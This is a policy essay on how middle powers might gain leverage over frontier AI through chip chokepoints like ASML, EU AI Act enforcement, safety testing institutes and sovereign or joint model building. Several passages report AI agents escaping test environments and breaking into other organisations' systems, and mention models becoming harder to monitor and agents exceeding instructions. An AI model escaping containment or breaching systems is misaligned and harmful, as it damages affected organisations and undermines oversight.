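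The Dutch controls left ASML time to sell to China, because the government issued licences that allowed shipments until January 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. American officials objected, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences. In October 2023 Washington had also claimed authority over somewhat older DUV machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs if they contained any American content. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, which returned the licensing of those machines to The Hague.

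Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials to find out who had exercised the leverage. One American said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". The Americans had held back from using the foreign direct product rule mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Dylan concludes that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage by itself.

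Former officials may exaggerate how much control they had, and the case leaves open how Washington would have responded to a serious Dutch threat. Still, the Netherlands came under pressure even though it had the strongest chokepoint in the industry.

An article from Bond University reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the United States doesn't control the most important lever in its contest with China. Park likewise argues that Washington can't substantially slow China without allied suppliers. This dependence explains why the United States negotiated at all. To encourage the Dutch, Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, at a cost to companies such as Lam Research, and agreed that allies could act later. The Dutch could influence the terms and timing but couldn't easily refuse.

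The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would leave them even less room. It would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to China and press allies to stop servicing machines at leading Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to do this work, while their American competitors are not. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece opposing the bill, the Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible 90-day extension, and the House version gives them 240 days. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies.

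ASML's finance chief has said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Dutch government has lobbied in Washington and asked the EU to examine what protective measures it could use. In early December 2026, Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence budget. If the Dutch protests succeed, the Netherlands will keep some freedom to sell to China, but this would not give it a say in American AI development.

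### Whether to invest in chokepoints

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for investing in such chokepoints. The paper considers four futures, which differ in the speed of AI progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. It finds chokepoints valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

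The main benefit of chip supply chain leverage would be protection against losing access to frontier models. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its most advanced models, then lifted the restriction. If progress accelerates and the best models become hard to copy, the US will have more reason to keep them for itself, but it might hesitate to exclude a country whose factories US developers need.

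But Dylan's interviews suggest that leaders may give little weight to retaliation they don't expect. Dylan sets three conditions for leverage: the leading power can't easily replace the supplier, it would lose more from a supply cutoff than the supplier's country would, and that country can withstand escalation for long enough to matter. ASML meets the first condition, but the Netherlands probably fails the other two.

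Brookings also opposes using these positions to apply pressure, because it thinks this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It expects that even a cautious joint effort could lead Washington to threaten conditions on chip exports or stricter cloud contract terms. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it blocked chip exports after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker.

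These objections apply more to using a chokepoint than to owning one. ASML and TSMC bring in large revenues whether or not their governments threaten anyone, so the investment can pay off without giving a state any political leverage. Acquiring a chokepoint is the harder problem. Government subsidies covered about half of ASML's research budget in its early years, and the company took decades to reach its monopoly. Some attempts will fail, and a government that starts now may not have a useful chokepoint before the dangers it worries about arrive.

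### Access or safety measures

Export controls on ASML have already influenced frontier AI development by slowing Chinese companies. But Washington chose the target, and did so to stay ahead of China. It is unclear whether this made the world safer. The controls may have given American developers more room for caution, or just helped them build more powerful systems first.

Proposals for middle powers to use their leverage mostly seek access to frontier AI. Leicht suggests that contributing to the supply chain could give a leading state a reason to share its best security-relevant models. Forethought, a research group, proposes a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them frontier AI. If the United States refused, the allies could threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead. The foreign direct product rule would be an immediate obstacle to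 such sales by ASML. The threat would also be a bad way to obtain safety measures, because carrying it out would strengthen another competitor in the race.

States that supply the chip industry can more easily bargain for access to American AI than for a slowdown in its development. American developers want foreign customers, and a government would notice at once if they cut off its access. Slowing development would require the United States to risk its lead over China. Forethought expects that Washington may refuse, especially if it thinks the chance of losing control of AI is low. Even if Washington agreed, a supplier couldn't tell from its own sales whether a developer was keeping its promises.

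ASML also has no direct dealings with most AI developers. It sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which supplies the data centres where developers train their models. A Dutch safety condition would have to be in each of those contracts, and each company would have reason to resist it. TSMC is one step closer to the developers, but Taiwan is the supplier state least able to risk a dispute with Washington.

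A supplier state is more likely to win smaller concessions than a pause, because they demand far less of a developer. As part of a deal that also secures access, it could ask for prompt reports of serious incidents, or for its safety institute to test models before release. Its government would still have to decide how much access it was willing to give up for these concessions.

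## Leverage from market rules and safety testing

A country or bloc with many customers can set conditions for selling in its market, just as a country that supplies chips can attach conditions to its exports. The EU requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models there to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Developers let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models because they want its expertise, although Britain has no such law.

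### The Brussels effect

Leicht doubts that safety advocates can still rely on the Brussels effect, in which companies apply one market's rules to the products they sell everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the effect in 2012 and set out five conditions for it. The market must be too large to give up. Its regulators must have the skill and powers to enforce their rules, and must choose stricter rules than other countries do. The rules must target something that can't easily move abroad, such as consumers. Making separate versions of a product for different markets must be impractical or expensive.

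Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer earns €3 billion a year in profit from Europe. A safeguard would cost €200 million a year if the developer applied it worldwide, while a separate European version would cost €500 million, so it applies the safeguard worldwide. If the safeguard also cost the developer €1 billion a year in lost sales elsewhere, the separate version would be cheaper. If every way of complying cost more than €3 billion a year, the developer would leave Europe.

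The developer could also delay its European release. If a required test takes three months, it can release the model in the United States at once and in Europe three months later, which costs it €750 million in European profit. Waiting everywhere would cost it more, because it would lose three months of profit in every market. With a Europe-only delay, Europeans would go without the model for three months, while attackers elsewhere could already use it against them.

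Schwab and colleagues review an argument that AI rules spread less easily than data protection rules did. Companies rebuilt their storage and consent systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documentation. A rule that forces a change to the model itself can spread, but only if the EU specifies it early enough. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice all apply to the model, so companies that sign the code will find it too expensive to customise the model for each market.

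Both arguments are plausible, but for different duties. A developer can easily publish a summary of its training data only in Europe. It could also switch off a filter on users' requests in other regions, but if it has trained a model to refuse help with weapons, it would have more trouble selling a second version without that training. Security during testing is the hardest to limit to one market, because an agent that escapes from a test environment can reach computers in any country.

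### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act, passed in 2024, has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware from attack. An open licence doesn't exempt a systemic-risk model from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

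Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Developers of such models must address risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

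Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it set out their approach in a safety framework and describe each model in a report. The chapter also calls for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a user could already do. Schwab and colleagues found only one other document in their sample that mentions such tests.

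On loss of control, the chapter requires the developer not to proceed if its own assessment finds the risk unacceptable, but it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. The protection therefore depends on the developer's skill and honesty. So does the reporting of near misses, where something goes wrong without causing harm, because a near miss leads to a report only if the developer has reason to think it seriously undermines the model's safety case.

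The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't create a legal presumption of it. Only a formal European standard could do that, and Schwab and colleagues note that none exists yet for general-purpose models.

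### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can now also demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also raised the possibility of restricting or recalling models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

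The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those questioned.

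The code didn't prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from breaking into other organisations' systems, although both companies had already signed it. However, some of the incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

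On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The duty to report therefore does little about incidents that developers haven't noticed.

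Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has yet confirmed this interpretation.

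Even if the official is right, the Commission might have no case against a developer with weak containment until an agent had escaped. The prospect of a fine could still persuade the developer to improve its test environments, which would make every country safer because an escaped agent can reach any of them. Containment is therefore the duty with the clearest worldwide benefit, but the Act's reach over it is also the most doubtful.

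By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Virkkunen said enforcement always begins with requests for information and formal investigations may follow. Every company answered the August requests, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Leicht doubts that the EU would enforce its rules against a developer that resists, and these responses don't settle that question.

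The Commission will also need ways to check what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify how much compute developers use and whether their test results are accurate. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission has begun to build its own secure environments for testing advanced models. The Commission has also hired METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, to advise on how to assess loss of control.

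### What the EU adds to American state law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so they would face some of these duties even without the EU. California's Senate Bill 53, mainly a transparency law, requires large developers to disclose how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report "critical safety incidents". The EU has no direct counterpart to either category, so a developer can't send the same report to both governments.

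The EU law also covers smaller models, makes evaluation compulsory and lets the regulator test a model or remove it from the market. Virkkunen says it obliges developers of very capable models to use outside testers, but Schwab and colleagues find that the EU's technical rules stop short of requiring them.

The EU and Californian laws also share some gaps. Neither has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, or to speed up a case because the harm would be irreversible.

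If OpenAI improves its test environments, it will be hard to tell how much the EU contributed. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that several American states are also investigating, and OpenAI has its own reasons to avoid another break-in. The EU's influence would be clearer if a developer changed a model worldwide to meet a demand that only the Commission had made. So far, the Commission's public demands have been for information, which a company can supply without changing its model.

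### Rules in twenty middle-power jurisdictions

Few other middle powers have laws that could put similar pressure on developers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, to test models or check claims about them, and to report serious incidents, as well as bans and the monitoring of breaches. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The study leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules.

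The researchers found 101 relevant documents, including laws, strategies and draft bills, containing 382 provisions. Only 22% of these, or about 84, are in binding law. South Africa has no provisions of any kind, and Chile and Nigeria have only bills. The EU is the only jurisdiction with a general AI law that is binding in all four areas.

Few rules on safety testing bind AI developers. One study found 136 provisions on testing across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's 2025 AI law. The study's abstract contradicts the finding on Korea by stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. The discrepancy may come from the wording of the Korean law, which applies to "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and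 companies that use their models.

Even where rules call for testing, companies often test themselves. Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent tester, with some offering a choice. Most provisions don't define a failing score or result. The researchers found no binding duty on developers to report incidents anywhere outside the EU.

These figures describe what the documents contain, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although the sample includes no binding Japanese law. The categories come partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to score well. The study also predates Australia's November announcement of mandatory duties for frontier developers.

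Even so, middle powers' legal influence on developers depends heavily on the EU. If the EU weakened its rules or failed to enforce them, Korea would be the only jurisdiction in the sample that legally requires developers to test their models.

### How the UK AI Security Institute gets access

Britain has relied on the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests what frontier models can do, whether their safeguards hold up and how much they would help someone build a weapon. The institute has no statutory mandate, so it tests the models that companies choose to submit. Developers have reason to cooperate because the institute may find a weakness before criminals do, and because customers and governments are more likely to trust an outside assessment than the developer's own.

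The institute can find out, for example, how often a model completes a simulated network attack or whether an agent exceeds its instructions during a test. A developer could use such results to improve its safeguards or decide who should have access to a model.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute can't compel a developer to change a model, whatever its tests find. Developers can still choose to fix the problems it finds. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had fixed some weaknesses in its safeguards after the institute reported them.

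A fix of this kind doesn't show that the institute affected whether or when OpenAI released a model. Showing that would require evidence that the developer had planned a release, received a finding and changed its plan because of it. Usually only the developer has all of this evidence, and it may prefer to present a delay as its own decision.

Voluntary access leaves gaps in what the institute can test. A developer can use an unreleased model internally, as OpenAI did before the Medicare breach, for months before submitting it to anyone. Private evaluators with similar voluntary arrangements say their access is inconsistent and they get days rather than weeks to test a model. That may be enough time to find a dangerous ability, but it isn't enough to rule one out.

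The institute must also stay on good terms with the companies it tests. If it published a damaging result or demanded a delay, the developer could refuse to submit its next model. But a company may share more with testers who can't fine it than with a regulator who can. A legal right of access would remove the threat of refusal but might make developers more guarded. The incident-reporting law that Britain is considering would help the government learn about failures, but it wouldn't by itself give testers access to models.

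Eleven jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results, but it needs more technical capacity. The British institute needs legal authority.

### Whether Singapore, Norway or Canada could do the same

A small market gives a government much less leverage than the EU has. Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes €150 million a year in one country, a twentieth of its European profit. If the country demanded a new safeguard that cost €200 million, the developer would do better to leave. But if the country copied a rule that the developer already follows in Europe, compliance would cost little extra and the developer would probably stay. The country would gain its own legal right to incident reports and test results, but it wouldn't make the model safer than the EU had already made it unless it enforced the rule better.

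Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market, so it can adopt European rules without asking developers for anything new. Switzerland hasn't passed its own AI law, and an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted attributes this to the EU AI Act's reach beyond EU borders. Other governments may try to copy the Act and fail. Chile's government proposed a text closely modelled on it, but companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed the proposal, and the administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it.

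Governments can also set conditions as customers. Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires checks before a system is used and again after a major update. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether they can shut down an AI system without it resisting. These conditions apply only to suppliers that want government contracts, so they protect public services more than they change how developers build models.

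Singapore is well placed to compete on expertise. It has published detailed testing methods, including tests for specific kinds of attack, but none is compulsory. Its government has also committed to testing frontier models itself. Canada is expanding its own institute and has advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models, but its voluntary code for AI companies has little influence because the main frontier developers haven't signed it.

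Norway has started by working with Britain. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, sets out plans for the two governments to share testing practices and knowledge of the risks of advanced AI. The statement isn't legally binding and includes no commitment to give Norway access to unreleased models. Norwegian testers could learn from the British institute but would still need a developer's permission to test a model before its release.

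A testing institute costs far less than a frontier model and doesn't require a large domestic market. But if developers give existing evaluators only a few days to test a model, they are unlikely to do the same for every country that asks. A small institute would have a better chance of getting access if it tested something the others couldn't, such as a model's safeguards in Norwegian, or shared its staff and results with an institute that already had access.

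## Sovereign investment, alone and jointly

Testing institutes examine models that belong to someone else, but many governments also want AI that no foreign company or government can take away from them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects that put substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data for strategic reasons. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 184, from a $4.2 million shared computer at the University of Cape Town to a $3.54 billion cloud service in Abu Dhabi.

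No country, including the United States, controls everything that frontier AI needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore uses the term "partial sovereignty". How much protection a state gets depends on which parts it pays for.

### Five levels of sovereign AI

The cheapest investment is in skilled staff. Engineers who understand AI models can help a government compare suppliers, question a developer's safety claims and contain the agents its own agencies run. But they can't keep a foreign service running if its owner withdraws it, and they may leave. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now treats the sale as a cautionary tale about losing control of a promising company, though many people saw it as a vote of confidence in British AI.

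Data centres for inference cost more. They let a country process its confidential data at home and keep its AI services running if a foreign cloud company cuts it off. Woodward and Rogoyski include control over inference among the forms of sovereignty that small and middle powers can achieve. But a data centre needs chips and a model, and both usually come from abroad. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. The Abu Dhabi service, which is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a cloud operated by the American company Oracle. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence from one part of the American supply chain to another.

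A government can train an open-weight model further on its own language, laws or medical records. Having its own copy protects it against losing access to that version, but this protection weakens as the model ages, unless the developer keeps publishing new ones. The copy also retains many of the developer's choices about training data and values, and its licence may limit what the government can do with it. The licence for Meta's Llama, the most common starting point for national models, prohibits most military uses.

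Training a national model from scratch removes the dependence on foreign releases and licences, and gives local engineers practice they can't get by adapting someone else's model. CNAS knew of 21 such projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All are far behind the frontier. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 40 times as many.

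Only a frontier model protects a country against the gap in access to the best models. If American companies could use those models some months before anyone else, they might find software flaws, patent new materials and improve their products before foreign rivals could start. Leicht thinks a few months matter little as long as a new product takes two years to reach the market. If AI also speeds up manufacturing and research, each lead could help produce the next.

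Building a frontier model is also the only one of these investments that would give a country direct control over how one frontier system is built and released. The cheaper investments mainly reduce the country's exposure.

### What a frontier model costs

Inference costs rise with the number of users, so a small country can afford them and can start with a small data centre. Training costs the same however many people use the model, and a small country has fewer users to spread that cost across. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies.

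*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million. At the projected growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, the cost would reach $6.6 billion in 2028. That would be $660 per person in a country of 10 million people, but about $13 in a coalition of 500 million.

At this rate, a budget that covered an entire leading training run in 2025 would cover about 7% of one in 2028. Woodward and Rogoyski put cost growth at two to three and a half times a year.

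The estimates are also uncertain and may be too low. Abecassis and colleagues start from figures for one company's models and acknowledge that the method has significant limitations. They projected that a training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, but note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion by then. The cost of a single run also excludes failed experiments, staff and the next model. Buying the computers costs more than a single run, because their cost is spread over many runs. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025.

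American companies' spending is a better guide to what it takes to stay competitive, and national programmes are tiny by comparison. South Korea's government put about 200 billion won ($136 million) into its project to build national AI models, according to The Korea Times (2025). Brookings expects the five big American firms to invest $700 billion a year, a rate at which they would match the South Korean sum in about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

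This comparison understates South Korea's relative investment, because the model project is only part of its public spending on AI, and much of the American money pays for computers that serve customers. But a programme fifty times as large would still be only 1% of the American total. The EU's planned "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, have a budget of €20 billion over several years, or about 3% of what the five companies spend in one year.

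The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. South Korea, Italy and Australia have no major AI chip clusters publicly known to be operating. Gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier.

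### South Korea's model competition

South Korea has run one of the most ambitious national model programmes. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, gave them access to computing power and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. It required the teams to train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for adapting existing foreign models, as The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports. It also dropped NC AI.

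The ministry then offered a place to a new or returning team, but the eliminated companies didn't want it. A company official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) said many firms saw little return for the risk. The start-up Motif Technologies eventually joined.

One of the first models, SK Telecom's A.X K1, shows what a well-equipped national team can do. The company trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips that it had bought itself. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them at a time, and its training data contained about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

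*6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations*

If the model was trained on the data once, its training compute was a fifth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

The results improved quickly. The Newspim report *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* compares scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. The best Korean model's score rose from 32 in January to 47 in August, while the best score in the world rose from 51 to 63. The gap narrowed from 19 points to 16, and the Korean score rose from 63% of the leader's to 75%.

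Motif 3, the model that scored 47, ranked tenth worldwide and first among models from outside the United States and China, but the government eliminated Motif on 18 August. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 marks, and the rest came from experts and users. Motif received 14.1 of the 25 marks for user evaluation, while the four teams averaged 17.6 (Han, 2026, *Second Round of Dokpamo*). A vice-minister quoted in The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026) said Motif's technology was outstanding but its model was less usable.

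That choice made sense if the aim was to get Korean AI into offices and factories. One of the three remaining teams, Upstage, is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, which could reduce Upstage's dependence on Nvidia. The choice is harder to explain if the aim was to reach the frontier. The government will provide the three teams with about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first.

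Officials seem unsure which aim they have. On the day the vice-minister said the gap with the leaders had narrowed, Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap was still significant. Han reports that the government sees limits to spreading support across competing teams and may concentrate on frontier AI.

### Mistral, Apertus and the wider pattern

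Abecassis and colleagues present France's Mistral, a private company, and China's DeepSeek as evidence that good design can partly make up for a smaller budget. But Newspim reported that all four Korean models scored higher in August than the main European and Canadian ones. Mistral has nonetheless become a supplier to other governments. Its models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common base for national models, after Llama. This gives countries that want to avoid American and Chinese models an alternative, though Mistral's models aren't the best available.

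Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A model behind the frontier can therefore be the best choice for a narrow task. Apertus wouldn't help much against an attacker with a far more capable model, but it lets the canton translate its files without sending them to a foreign company.

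Most countries have started with computers. Of the 41 projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026, 80% were for infrastructure. India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan are among the few with working programmes in compute, models and data, while 40% of the countries in the index have only one project. More than three-fifths of all the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

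Ten countries account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine planned and actual spending, so the true distribution may differ. CNAS concludes that for most economies sovereign AI "means managing rather than eliminating dependencies". National programmes have produced useful models and trained a growing number of engineers, but none has produced a frontier model.

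### Proposals to share the cost

Training is a fixed cost, so several proposals would have middle powers share it. ECFR's "club" would begin with joint research and shared computers. ECFR suggests that the EU give other club members access to its gigafactories in return for payment and access to their computers, including those of Britain's research programme and Canada's planned Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. It also wants the club to bet on cheaper routes to advanced AI. It sees a model in the Frontier AI Initiative, which France and Germany announced in November 2025 to attract funding and the backing of 30 leading researchers.

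One of ECFR's suggested bets is AI for robots and other physical machines. Brookings points out that China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation, and recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated services, where customers care more about security and control than about price. This is a more modest plan, based on the assumption that the frontier will stay elsewhere.

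Abecassis and colleagues are more ambitious, arguing that a partnership could produce frontier models by pooling compute, researchers and data. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and they expected five European gigafactories to add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Meta has struggled to reach the frontier despite its abundant computing power, which suggests that researchers matter as much as chips.

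The figure for researchers overstates what a partnership could count on. It includes people who grew up in Canada or France but now work in California and may not want to return. Citations also measure the influence of papers, some of them old, while a frontier project needs people who have recently trained very large models. The leading companies can pay these people extremely well.

In April 2026 Canada's Cohere agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said that Canada and Europe need to work together to gain scale. A merger can spare the two companies some duplicated research and give them a larger home market, but it doesn't change the order of magnitude of their budgets.

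### The $500 billion project

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes what he thinks a serious attempt by a country to build its own frontier model would require. He wrote it in June 2026, just after the US government caused Anthropic's best model to be withdrawn worldwide. He assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on the US for access to them. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model, whatever the price. Leicht doubts that things are that bad yet. He says some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd.

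In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is 3,000 times the number South Korea is providing to its three teams. If the EU's five gigafactories all opened at their planned size and were used only for this project, they would supply about a sixth of the chips needed.

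The full coalition would be the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to prefer their own arrangements with Washington, so the project would probably have to start with the EU, Canada and Australia.

Those three have a combined GDP of about $25 trillion a year, using rounded figures for 2025. The project would cost $125 billion a year:

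*$125 billion ÷ $25 trillion = 0.5% of GDP*

The full coalition has a GDP of roughly $35.6 trillion, which would lower the cost to 0.35% of GDP. Even the higher figure is a quarter of the 2% of GDP that NATO long asked its members to spend on defence. If the full coalition split the cost in proportion to GDP, South Korea would pay about $27 billion over four years. It could afford that, but it would be nearly 200 times what the government put into its model project.

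Leicht calls his figure an educated guess, and it could be too high or too low. It is more than twenty times what Abecassis and colleagues project the leading cluster will cost in 2028, but they priced a single cluster and counted on computers that Europe had already ordered, while Leicht's figure covers four years of competition by a newcomer that starts from almost nothing. The figure could be too low because $125 billion a year is less than a fifth of what the five American companies are investing in 2026. Leicht estimates that the first six months of delay would add at least $100 billion.

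### A company with many governments behind it

Leicht proposes that the coalition's members put in all the money at the start, with no way to withdraw it. Otherwise the United States could persuade one member to leave by offering it data centres and an exemption from export controls, and the others would have to replace that member's contribution. The coalition would then set up a private company organised like an American frontier developer. The company would hire experienced engineers from existing developers at high salaries and give them as much computing power as it could buy.

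Governments would stay out of daily decisions. Each would appoint a "czar" who understood both politics and the technology, and only these representatives would deal with the company's leaders. Leicht insists on copying the structure of the existing companies because no other is known to have produced a frontier model.

He expects the United States to be hostile. It could impose tariffs, reduce military or intelligence cooperation, threaten European security through its policy on Ukraine, or block exports of Nvidia chips. A less obvious weakness is that frontier developers now do much of their programming with AI agents, and the best of these are American. Losing access to them would slow the project's engineers and put it further behind, though the project could try to use Chinese open-weight agents until it had built its own.

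The coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory in return, but the Dutch have had little success using that kind of leverage to resist American pressure. Leicht also hopes that Washington won't take the project seriously until the chips have arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a group of governments publicly committing $500 billion.

A reply to the essay by guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes a cheaper first test of the coalition, in which members would pool their positions in the supply chain and bargain for access to American models. If that worked, they would save $500 billion, and if the coalition broke up, they would find out before spending the money. But a failed attempt would use up time and warn Washington, making a later project harder.

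Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. He would still rather have allies contribute to an American-led system in return for access to its models. He would change his mind if Washington blocked such deals and governments became willing to pay.

### Airbus and CERN

Supporters of joint development often cite two European successes. Airbus, which began as a consortium of European aircraft makers, broke the American dominance of large passenger jets. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, gave European countries accelerators that none could have built alone.

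Both examples show that governments can share the cost of a very expensive technical project for decades. CERN's members contribute in proportion to their economies, a formula that a joint AI project could copy. But CERN does basic research and publishes its results. Its members don't compete to sell its discoveries, and a discovery is worth nearly as much if it comes a year late. A frontier model is commercially and militarily valuable, and loses much of that value when a better one appears. The members of a joint AI project would also have to agree on who could use the model, for what, and whether to publish it.

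Airbus is a closer comparison in this respect, because it had to win customers from an established American rival. However, a successful airliner sells for decades, which gives a late entrant time to recover its investment, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year. Airbus could also buy American engines, because their makers wanted the business and the US government had little reason to stop them. It would have a much stronger reason to keep chips from a rival AI project.

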